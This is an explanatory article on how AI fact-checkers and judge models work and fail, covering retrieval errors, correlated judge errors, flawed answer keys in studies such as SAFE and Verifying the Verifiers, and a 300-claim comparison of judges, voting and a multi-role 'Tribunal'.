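# Checking AI fact-checkers: judge models, bad search results and independent audits

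## How an AI fact-checker works and where it can go wrong

An AI fact-checker is a computer system that takes a claim, gathers evidence about it, usually by searching the web, and returns a verdict. A common scheme has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. The system usually adds a short explanation with links. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, perform most of these tasks. Because these models make mistakes, developers often have a second one, the judge model, assess the verdict or the reasons behind it. The judge can also make mistakes, and the reliability of its approval depends on where errors enter the process and what material it receives.

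Fact-checking began as newsroom work. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) reports that one professional verdict takes hours or days. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 121 works, describes a professional routine of nine stages, from monitoring public debate to correcting verdicts after publication. Researchers automated part of this routine: spotting claims, matching them with earlier checks, retrieving evidence, choosing a label and writing a justification. Older systems compared claims with a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, while many newer ones search the live web. A published human check names the source that settled the matter, but Kekatos and colleagues find that automated systems generally leave no such record in a form that others can check. A reader therefore cannot tell a confident mistake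 from a correct answer.

### One claim, step by step

Suppose someone posts that the fictional Eastmere council cut its library budget by 40 percent in 2025 and closed two branches. According to the council's accounts, the library budget fell from £5.0 million to £4.6 million, or 8 percent. The 40 percent cut applied only to the fund for new books, but two branches did close.

A language model first splits the post into claims that it can check one at a time, here one about the budget and one about the branches. A single text often contains both true and false claims. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a chatbot answer that gave Jupiter a higher density than Saturn but still concluded that Jupiter was the less dense planet. The program extracted five claims from the answer and rated three of them factual. A system then needs a rule for combining the ratings into one verdict.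 *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) rates the whole claim false if any part is false, and unverifiable if no part is false but at least one remains open. Under that rule the Eastmere post is false, even though the branches closed.

Errors can begin when the model extracts a claim. If it changes "library budget" to "library cuts", every later step checks a different statement. Kekatos and colleagues found that none of the 121 works they reviewed formally specifies how to put a claim into checkable form.

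The system next writes search queries. A query that repeats the claim, such as "Eastmere library budget cut 40 percent", will mostly bring up pages that repeat the number, while "Eastmere council adopted budget 2025" leads to the council's accounts. FactSearch writes two queries for each claim to reduce this bias towards confirmation, and by default sends them to five search engines at once.

During retrieval, the model may report a **fabricated source**, which is a page, quotation or search result that does not exist. For example, it might cite an Eastmere Gazette article that the newspaper never published, with a plausible web address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested addresses cited by ten models and research agents, mostly from the 2025 generation, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1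 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the model, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses failed to open and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Other addresses that fail to open are dead links to pages that once existed. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1 percent of addresses failed to open, but only 3.5 percent also lacked an archive record. The archive misses some real pages, so these figures are estimates.

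A **false source** is a real page that contains wrong information. For example, a campaign group may have misread the accounts and written that the whole library budget fell by 40 percent. The source could also be a planted page, put online to mislead whoever retrieves it.

A search can return more text than the model will read, so the system selects an evidence packet, the passages it will base the verdict on. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) limited the packet to eight passages and 16,000 characters. An **irrelevant source**, such as a true report on Eastmere's 2023 budget, can mislead the model and also push a useful passage out of the packet. When Arya and colleagues' system kept only relevant documents, its macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives each verdict label equal weight, rose by 14.7 percent.

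The model then compares the packet with the claim. Even when the evidence is sound, it can return a **verdict that does not follow** from it, for example "supported" because the figure 40 percent appears somewhere in the library section of the accounts. Pavlíček and colleagues report a case in which a small, 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 checked the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The search found the right sentence, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. An automatic rule found no passage supporting that incorrect verdict and replaced it with "not enough information", which was also wrong.

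An AI fact-checker abstains, using the label "not enough information", when it decides that the evidence does not settle a claim. Abstaining is right when evidence is missing, but a system can also abstain because it failed to use evidence it had. In one set-up tested by Pavlíček and colleagues, the system gave this label to 34 claims that the answer key (the labels, usually written by people, against which researchers score verdicts) marked as supported or refuted. The packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of these, and automatic rules overturned its decisive verdict on the other 18. *Peerify* (2026), a test on claims from peer reviews of scientific papers, found a similar problem. In the part of the test with the firmest labels, 55 percent of errors occurred when the model had the correct passage but rejected it because a fine detail was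 missing. In another 36 percent, the passage never reached the model.

The fact-checker finally writes an explanation with links, and this step can add new errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three research systems in which models pass text to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports came from the model that assembles the report. About 31 percent of those errors were statements unsupported by the material that model had received. The rest were citation errors, such as missing or incomplete references, so a bad link does not always mean a false statement.

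An overall accuracy figure does not show which step failed. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, compared 16 models stage by stage and found that accuracy on verdicts alone did not match competence across the whole process. The weakest step also depends on the conditions. Pavlíček and colleagues first used small collections in which a single search found nearly all the evidence, and most of the errors they could trace came after the search. When the same system searched full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

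### What the judge model can see

A verdict-only judge receives the written verdict and any explanation attached to it. A packet judge also receives the evidence packet. A searching judge does its own search for evidence on the live web. The table shows what each judge could detect in principle, leaving aside anything it might recall from training.

| Error | Verdict-only judge | Packet judge | Searching judge |
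|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | No | Rarely: an invented passage can look like a real one | Yes, by trying to open the page |
| False source | No | Only if another passage contradicts it | Yes, if it finds a better source |
| Irrelevant source | No | Yes | Yes, if it also receives the packet |
| Verdict that does not follow | Only if the explanation contradicts the verdict | Yes | Yes, if it also receives the packet |

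*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows that a judge model can miss an error when it doesn't see the evidence. In the paper's main example, someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build an upper story onto a home, and a chatbot answered that its source passages did not allow an estimate. A judge model given only that answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the answer and cited a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

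The three researchers, who work at the company Hosho, then ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 human-labeled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using the most expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. Stronger models released since then may have memorized more facts, but they still cannot compare a verdict with a passage they are not given.

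The single judge in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is a packet judge, because it reads the claim and the packet but cannot search. A packet judge can only check a verdict against the evidence in the packet. If the Eastmere packet holds only the campaign group's page, the judge should approve "supported", because that verdict follows from the evidence it was given.

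A judge that can search the web could find the council's accounts and the 8 percent figure in them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first answers from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and answers again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the item for a person. The designers choose a tolerable error rate α and use examples with known answers to set the uncertainty thresholds so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives is at most α. With α at 20 percent, the model Qwen3-14B settled about 45 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, without searching. But a judge that sends much the same queries to the same search engine as the fact-checker can retrieve the same planted page.

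### Catch rate and false alarm rate

A judge's catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts that it flags. Its false alarm rate is the share of correct verdicts that it flags as wrong. Suppose a fact-checker gives 1,000 verdicts, 900 of them correct:

| | Judge flags the verdict | Judge passes the verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 90 | 810 | 900 |
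| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 70 of the 100 wrong verdicts, a catch rate of 70 percent, and 90 of the 900 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. More than half of its 160 flags are false alarms because correct verdicts far outnumber wrong ones. It also approves 30 wrong verdicts. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that flags everything has a perfect catch rate.

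The share of verdicts that the judge passes can differ from the fact-checker's accuracy. In this example, the judge passes 84 percent of verdicts, although 90 percent are correct. If the fact-checker were right only half the time, the same judge would pass 60 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same two error rates to illustrate the distortion. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive case, so its "specificity" is the catch rate here. Correcting the figure requires both rates, and measuring them requires a set of verdicts whose correctness has been established independently of the judge.

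### Why agreement is not enough

If a fact-checker and a judge each get 10 percent of true-or-false claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 percent of claims, and about one in 82 of the agreed verdicts will be wrong. If they get the same claims wrong (shared errors), they will always agree, and one in ten of the agreed verdicts will be wrong. Agreement alone does not show whether their errors are unrelated or shared. Shared errors make the fact-checker look more accurate than it is. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

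Larger panels help less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to the comparison step of a fact-check. The average correlation φ between the judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost always have matched it. Some of this clustering may come from hard items, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes about 38 items on which all 32 of its judges contradicted the human label. Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't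 solve the problem either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question in at least 80 percent of tries, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

Agreement between models can mislead researchers, as a case from Eldifrawi and colleagues shows. The claim was that the US Surgeon General had previously said that masks do not effectively protect the general public from the coronavirus, and the answer key marked it true. Llama 3.3-70B, Gemma 3-27B and GPT-OSS-120B all called it false after reading that officials later reversed their guidance. Eldifrawi and colleagues concluded that the answer key's evidence was out of date. But the claim is about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, which a later reversal does not change, so the three models seem to have made the same mistake.

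### Where the checking stops

A judge that weighs evidence and returns a verdict is also a fact-checker. It needs checking for the same reasons as the system it checks, and so would a third model placed above it. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that such a chain can end only at an anchor whose errors do not share an origin with those of the system under test. Another language model is external to the system but fails this condition. The argument is conceptual and somewhat too absolute, since Kohli's nine judges were still worth about two votes rather than one. But it does identify the practical question of where an independent anchor (a person, a registry or an original document) enters the chain.

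For the Eastmere post, the adopted budget settles the 8 percent figure, and a register of open libraries settles which branches are open. A finance officer could explain where the 40 percent figure came from. Each source can settle only a limited question. For example, the Wayback Machine can show that a page once existed, but not that it was accurate.

Human judgments can also serve as a reference for testing an AI fact-checker, but people disagree. When Hirsch and colleagues had two annotators classify each of 50 sentences, their agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a third person settled their differences. Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers to assess 174 claims less than a day old, which gave them human verdicts to compare with their system's. Badshah and colleagues' error guarantee rests on known answers, but in one of their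 three scoring methods another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, decides whether an answer matches the reference, so that check is not fully independent of AI judgment.

Yin adds that, even with a good anchor, checking can confirm the evidence someone has found but cannot prove, in an open world, that nothing is missing. For example, the adopted budget establishes an 8 percent cut on the day of the vote, but the council may have amended it a month later.

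## Google's SAFE and the problem of wrong answer keys

When an AI fact-checker's verdict differs from the answer key, researchers usually count it as the system's mistake. In March 2024, a team from Google DeepMind and Stanford University reported that when their system, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), disagreed with the human labels, SAFE was usually right. It ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so its scores are out of date. The comparison still matters because most later tests also depend on human-written labels.

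### What SAFE did better than people

Wei, Yang and colleagues built SAFE to grade chatbot answers several paragraphs long, and describe it in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*. A language model first splits the answer into individual facts. It then rewrites each fact to make sense alone, turning "She won it twice" into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize twice", and discards facts that are irrelevant to the user's question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, reads the results, writes further queries based on what it finds, and rates the fact as supported or not supported.

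To compare SAFE with people, the team took about 16,000 facts from chatbot-written biographies that crowd workers had labeled for an earlier project. SAFE gave the same label as the workers on about 72 percent of them. The team then drew 100 facts at random from the other 28 percent and checked each one. SAFE was right on 76 and the workers on 19. Both were wrong on the remaining five, which was possible because facts could also be labeled irrelevant. Labeling with SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as human labeling.

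A news item, BTW Media's *Google and Stanford researchers launch AI fact-checking tool*, reported that SAFE checks facts "with 76% accuracy". That is a misreading, because the 76 percent applies only to facts on which SAFE and the workers disagreed. Overall accuracy also depends on the facts on which they agreed. If a is the share of those agreed labels that are correct, then:

- SAFE's accuracy = 0.72a + 0.28 × 0.76 = 0.72a + 0.213
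- the workers' accuracy = 0.72a + 0.28 × 0.19 = 0.72a + 0.053

The difference in accuracy between SAFE and the workers is 0.28 × 0.57, or about 16 percentage points, whatever the value of a. Allowing for chance in a sample of 100, the true difference probably lies between 12 and 20 points. The accuracies themselves depend on a. If every agreed label is correct, SAFE scores 93 percent and the workers 77. If a fifth of the agreed labels are wrong, the scores are 79 and 63. The team did not recheck any of the agreed facts, so the experiment cannot reveal errors that SAFE and the workers shared or establish SAFE's accuracy.

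The 16 points also depend on the judgment of the paper's own authors, who settled the disagreements and treated their labels as the truth. They had an obvious interest in the result, but a bigger problem is that they searched the open web, as SAFE had, while the crowd workers had judged the facts against Wikipedia. A worker who followed the instructions and marked a true fact as unsupported because Wikipedia did not mention it was counted as wrong. Some of SAFE's advantage therefore comes from having access to more sources.

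The experiment compared SAFE with crowd workers, not professional fact-checkers. According to Arya and colleagues, professionals go to original government reports and official statistics, interview experts and put their verdicts through an editorial process. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a cheap automated check beat a cheap human check on short biographical facts. That result was already useful to developers who had been paying for the human check.

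If the paper's rulings are sound, the crowd workers were wrong on at least 0.28 × 0.81, or 23 percent, of all the facts. A researcher who used their labels as an answer key would have reported that SAFE was 72 percent accurate. With the disputed labels corrected, SAFE's verdicts could be up to 93 percent accurate.

### Rechecking fourteen answer keys

One wrong answer key could be an accident of one project. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) sampled 1,749 items from 14 public test sets, with documents that ranged from news and conversations to medicine and law. Each item has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. A system tested on these items doesn't search for evidence, so the test isolates the step in which a fact-checker compares a claim with its evidence packet.

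Some statements could not be checked as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," which doesn't specify what "this" is. Before the recheck began, a language model removed about 42 percent of the candidate statements for faults of this kind, and a simple word-matching rule removed a few more that merely copied the document.

Reading all 1,749 remaining items again would have taken too long, so Seo and colleagues used models to find the suspicious ones. Four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) rated the items using SAFE's instructions. At least one model contradicted the human label on about 40 percent of the items. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then assessed the reasoning behind the contradicting verdicts three times, with different instructions each time, to check whether the reasoning covered every important part of the statement, whether the verdict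 followed from it, and whether each step was sound. Seo and colleagues kept an item as suspicious only if the reasoning passed all three checks.

That left 344 items, a fifth of the sample. Five of the paper's authors read them, two people to an item, at about four minutes each. They found that the human label was wrong on 117 items, 159 were ambiguous, and on the other 68 the label was right and the model was wrong. The mislabeled and ambiguous items make up about 16 percent of the 1,749 items sampled.

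The judge did well at finding bad labels. Of the 344 items it passed on for review, 276 (80 percent) had something wrong with them. In the other 68, the judge had approved faulty reasoning under all three instructions, and in nearly half of those the model had overlooked a detail of the statement. These errors were tolerable because a person made the final decision on every item. A developer who let the judge rewrite the answer key without review would have replaced some correct labels with wrong ones.

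The ambiguous items show why careful readers disagree about labels. One verdict depended on whether the reader knew that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. Readers can also disagree about whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a statement that says 1000. The largest group, 38 percent, involved documents that were incomplete or only hinted at the point. The two readers agreed on just 52 percent of items before a second round of review.

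The published counts imply that most of the corrections, at least 69 of 117, changed "not supported" to "supported", as one would expect if labelers had missed relevant sentences in long documents. The search method may exaggerate this pattern, because the four screening models lean towards "supported" on doubtful items and so would mainly have flagged "not supported" labels.

### How the rankings moved

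Seo and colleagues tested 13 verifiers: 12 general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, and MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task. They left the four screening models out of the ranking because those had helped decide which labels were suspect. The top six of the remaining nine are below, scored by macro-F1. The bottom three kept their places.

| Verifier | Score, original labels | Rank | Score, corrected set | Rank |
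|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, R1-distilled | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-distilled | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth on the corrected set, but its exact rank there means little because only half a point separates fourth place from sixth. The change relative to OpenAI's much larger o1 is more substantial. MiniCheck was 0.7 points ahead of o1 on the original labels and 4.2 points behind on the corrected set. A developer who had relied on the original scores might have chosen MiniCheck for its low cost, believing they could do so without losing accuracy.

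Random label errors would not have done this. With two labels and a share e of the key wrong at random, the accuracy gap between any two systems shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. If 6.7 percent of labels are wrong, a five-point gap becomes 4.3 points, and the better system stays ahead unless the sample is small. Two systems swap ranks when one matches the key's mistakes, or its debatable choices, more often than the other. MiniCheck seems to have done so, scoring 30.9 against the original labels on the 159 ambiguous items, while o1 scored 9.4.

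Random guessing would score around 50 on those items, so both figures are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suspect this is because the test sets follow slightly different conventions for doubtful cases. The way the items were selected probably also lowered the scores. An item could enter the ambiguous group only if one of the four screening models had contradicted its label, and other large models tend to contradict the same labels. For the same reason, the corrected ranking may favor models related to the screening models, such as o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. The readers also saw the model's argument when they ruled on each label, and the judge had picked those arguments because they seemed sound, so some readers may have been too easily persuaded. The direction of the change is credible, but its size is less certain.

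Another result supports the idea that an answer key contains conventions as well as facts. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the instructions, almost every model improved, and o1 reached 88.7, the best score in the study. The examples had a large effect on ambiguous statements. Among those whose verdict depended on outside knowledge, the share that GPT-4o called supported fell from 91 percent to 66 percent. The documents and statements were the same in both runs, so the examples had changed how strictly the model read them.

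Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16 percent to the full collections, and it does not measure how many labels are wrong in test sets generally. They had already filtered out many bad statements, which lowers the figure. They also did not read the 1,405 items that their models and judge had not picked out, which may lower it further. If all four models agreed with a wrong human label, nobody looked at the item again. The SAFE study left the same gap by rechecking only disagreements.

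The proportion of ambiguous items also varied between sources. It was 14 of 100 for ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, and 1 of 90 for SciFact, which tests scientific claims. More elaborate labeling does not remove the problem. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024) uses a multi-stage procedure to label the intermediate steps of a fact-check as well as its final verdict, yet Seo and colleagues still judged 8 of the 100 items they took from it to be ambiguous. Errors in such labels affect any factuality score computed from them. The same is true when an organization writes its own answers for a public test, as the British charity Full Fact does.

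### PolitiFact and the Nobel ceremony

Professional fact-checkers make mistakes too, though they are better placed than crowd workers to find and correct them. In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Mike Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for about fifteen years, describes a case from late 2025. It concerns a sentence in the physics prize article on Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI: "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony."

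PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had reviewed Grokipedia in November and reported that the sentence had no citation and appeared to be wrong, because the prize for physiology or medicine had come first, at least in recent years. Caulfield wanted to use the error in a lesson and tried to work out how it had arisen. He put the sentence into Deep Background, a prompt of about 3,500 words he had written to guide a paid version of Claude through a fact-check, and the result was that Grokipedia was right.

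Grokipedia correctly described the order of the prizes at the Nobel ceremony, but PolitiFact checked its sentence against the order in which the winners are announced. The Nobel institutions announce the winners over several days in October, starting with medicine on Monday and physics on Tuesday. At the December ceremony, the presenters follow the order in Alfred Nobel's will, which begins with physics.

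Caulfield checked the model's answer against the program of the 2024 ceremony. The program listed no times, so he also went through a video of the event and found the moment each prize was presented. Physics was first. PolitiFact then asked the Nobel Foundation's staff, who confirmed that presenting physics first is the tradition, and it updated its article. Caulfield's argument that Grokipedia was right therefore holds up. So does PolitiFact's complaint about the missing citation, since a link to the ceremony program would probably have prevented the mistake.

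If a researcher had put this claim into a test before the correction, with PolitiFact's finding as the label, a system that correctly answered "supported" would have been marked wrong. Caulfield tried the claim on two versions of Google's AI Mode, a search tool built on the company's Gemini models. The free version confused the announcements with the ceremony and got the answer wrong, while the paid version, which takes longer to reason, got it right. Scored against the original label, the free version would probably have looked like the better fact-checker.

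Caulfield thinks people are too quick to blame an odd statement from an AI system on hallucination, the usual word for a model's inventions, and stop investigating. He guesses that this happened at PolitiFact, though he notes that the passage came from a news report, not a formal fact-check. He wrote up this single case because the result surprised him, so it doesn't show how often professionals are wrong. It does show how a label can go wrong at the first step of a fact-check. Once someone has read "presented" as "announced", a search for the announcement schedule will turn up excellent sources that confirm the misreading. A second person who is given only those sources will confirm it too.

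### Claims too new to have a key

A claim that appeared this morning has no answer key to correct, but the developer can still read the verdicts and judge whether they seem right. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, did this in November 2026 with a new AI agent he had built and tuned on a couple of hundred examples. He ran it overnight on 82 photos from X, read all 82 reports and found them brilliant. His opinion carries some weight because he knows the work well. But he built the agent, saw its arguments before reaching his own view and gives no count of errors, so the exercise does not produce an accuracy figure.

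Arya and colleagues did this more formally by comparing their system, RealTiCheck, with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 new claims. The comparison ran for six days, and the fact-checkers had to judge each claim on the evidence available at that moment, as the system did. On existing test sets, which have answer keys, unlike the new claims, the system had reached a macro-F1 of 0.81.

RealTiCheck assesses each piece of evidence separately, then applies a threshold to the share that supports the claim. If three of eight articles support a claim, or 37.5 percent, the system calls it supported at a threshold of 25 percent but not at 75 percent. The right setting depends on which mistake is worse. At 75 percent, the fact-checkers agreed with 88 percent of the system's "supported" verdicts, which suits a newsroom that wants to avoid endorsing falsehoods. At 25 percent, the system recognizes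 more of the claims that the fact-checkers considered supported, but it also makes more wrong endorsements. Its F1 score for supported claims at that threshold, which balances wrong endorsements against missed claims, was 0.83. A simple majority vote among the articles often did worse than a threshold chosen for the purpose.

How good a score of 0.83 is depends on what share of the claims were supported. A program that always answered "supported" would score 0.82 if 70 percent of them were, and 0.67 if half were. The 88 percent figure also depends on this share, because it is easier to be right about "supported" when most claims are supported.

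RealTiCheck's F1 score rose to 0.87 on the claims where the seven professionals were unanimous. Claims that divide professionals may be harder, so that the system makes more mistakes on them, or the system may do equally well on those claims but the human verdicts may be a poorer guide to the truth. Seo and colleagues' verifiers also scored higher once the disputed items were removed, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations in either case. Checks by different organizations seldom help, because they rarely cover the same claims. Arya and colleagues cite research in which only 6.5 percent of claims matched between PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, from 2016 to 2022.

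"Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with professionals who had the same day's evidence. That is a sensible standard for a tool that has to work within hours, and fairer than judging it in hindsight, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts turn out to be true. If the first reports of an event are wrong, the system and all seven fact-checkers can reach the same false verdict, which would still count as accurate. To find out how often this happened, someone would have to recheck the 174 claims months later, after official records and corrections had come out.

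RealTiCheck is meant to free fact-checkers for claims that demand more expertise and judgment, according to pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen*, a German-language news report from December 2026. Newsrooms would then have to identify those claims. An even split in the evidence is one sign of a difficult claim, but a claim can also be difficult when every article supports it, because the articles may all repeat one mistaken report.

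## A second model reading the same evidence: a test on 300 claims

A developer who doubts an AI fact-checker's verdicts can have the same evidence read again by a larger model, by the same model several times with a vote, or by several models that divide the work, some proposing arguments and another checking them. In November 2026, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and three colleagues at the University of Ostrava compared these options on 300 claims in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* With a small model, voting and divided roles each raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Larger models did worse by roughly ten points or more, mainly because they declined to give a verdict far more often.

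### The claims and the packets

The claims came from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a public collection of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had reviewed. For each claim, annotators wrote questions, answered them from web pages and chose one of the four verdicts. Their agreement on verdicts, corrected for chance, was 0.619, so this answer key, too, contains debatable labels.

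About three in five AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so raw scores on the collection are easy to misread. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older model, got 53.2 percent of 500 AVeriTeC claims right without reading any evidence. Always answering "refuted" would have scored around 60 percent. The Ostrava team therefore drew a more balanced sample of 300 claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence. Giving the same answer every time scores at most 35 percent on this sample, and accuracy figures from it do not carry over to the whole collection.

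For each claim, every procedure received the same evidence packet, usually eight passages. Some were the annotators' questions and answers about the claim, and the rest were distractors written for other claims but similar in wording. The team shuffled the passages and removed any sign of where they came from. No model could search for more evidence, so any difference between procedures came from how the models read the passages and decided on a verdict. The reading was easier than usual because the annotators' short answers are tidier than the web pages behind them.

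### The judge, the vote and the Tribunal

The single judge is a packet judge that gives its verdict after one reading. Its instructions are to answer "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim, and "refuted" if they contradict any part of it. It acts as the fact-checker in this test because it gives the first verdict, which the other procedures check or replace. The team tried four open models in this role: Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B), Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B.

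In the vote of five, the 9B judge reads the packet five times with the passages in a different order each time. The majority verdict wins, and a tie counts as "not enough information".

The third procedure, which the team calls a Tribunal, works in steps:

1. An Advocate looks for the strongest case that the evidence allows, and a Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Each proposes findings, which consist of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
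2. An ordinary computer program throws out any quotation that does not appear word for word in the passage it cites.
3. An Auditor reads the remaining quotations without knowing who proposed them or which side they were meant to help. It decides whether they show the claim to be true, false or neither.
4. The program admits a finding only if the Auditor's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes some fixed rules, for example about dates in numerical comparisons.
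5. The admitted findings determine the verdict. If they all support the claim, it is supported. If they all refute it, it is refuted. If they point both ways and nothing resolves the conflict, the evidence is conflicting. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The team hid the proposed relation from the Auditor because earlier research had found that a judging model gives a score closer to one it has been shown, even when instructed to ignore that number.

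A certificate is a verdict from this process together with its quotations. The Tribunal never certifies "not enough information", so the team scored its abstentions as that verdict. It also almost never certifies conflicting evidence, which was the verdict in two of the study's 958 certificates. Because 45 of the 300 claims had conflicting evidence, the Tribunal alone could in practice get no more than about 255 right. The team therefore also tested replacement, which uses the Tribunal's verdict when it issues a certificate and the judge's verdict when it abstains.

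### Results

"Definite verdicts" in the table are supported, refuted or conflicting.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Definite verdicts | Share of those correct | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 46 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 123 |
| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 159 | 76% | 59 |
| Nemotron 30B judge | 99 | 79 | 72% | 18 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 192 |
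| Tribunal alone, 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 111 |
| Tribunal alone, 27B in every role | 156 | 153 | 79% | 299 |
| 9B judge with 9B Tribunal replacement | 195 | – | – | 157 |

Four further Tribunals mixed the models, and across all six the number of correct verdicts ranged from 153 to 164.

The vote gained 3.3 points over the single 9B judge, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 6.7. Replacement gained 3.0 points, with an interval from 0 to 6. Both gains are small compared with the noise in the test. The vote differed from the single judge only in the order and number of readings, yet on 8 percent of the claims one was right and the other wrong. Both procedures processed about five times as much text as the single judge. The Tribunal and the vote were about equally accurate, but only the Tribunal leaves a record of quotations that a person can inspect.

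Voting among different models is no more dependable. On one of the three datasets in Kohli's study, the panel of nine judges scored 72.0 percent and its best member scored 71.8 percent. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

### Why the larger judges scored lower

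The 27B judge's definite verdicts were right slightly more often than the 9B judge's. But it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, including 59 of the 105 supported ones, while the 9B judge gave that answer on 93.

One of those claims said that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight-month prison sentences. A passage in the packet described a pair who threw bacon and got eight months each, but it didn't name them. The 9B judge called this a minor gap and answered "supported", which matched the answer key. The 27B and Gemma judges answered "not enough information" because nothing tied the named men to the event. They followed the instructions more literally than the annotators did. As in the answer keys that Seo and colleagues rechecked, the disagreement is about how strictly to read the evidence, and the score depends on the key's convention.

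Counting correct answers also treats a needless abstention and a wrong definite verdict as equally bad. The published counts imply that the 9B judge gave 50 wrong definite verdicts and the 27B judge gave 28. The 9B judge thus gave 22 more wrong verdicts, along with 30 more correct answers. If a wrong verdict does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the 27B judge is the better choice. A newsroom that publishes verdicts under its own name could easily consider a wrong verdict that harmful.

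Abstention also explains the Tribunal's low score. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the 9B judge had judged correctly. The Tribunal's certificates were slightly more reliable than the judge's definite verdicts, but there were fewer of them. In most of the abstentions, the proposers had submitted findings, but the Auditor had determined that the quotations neither proved nor disproved the claim.

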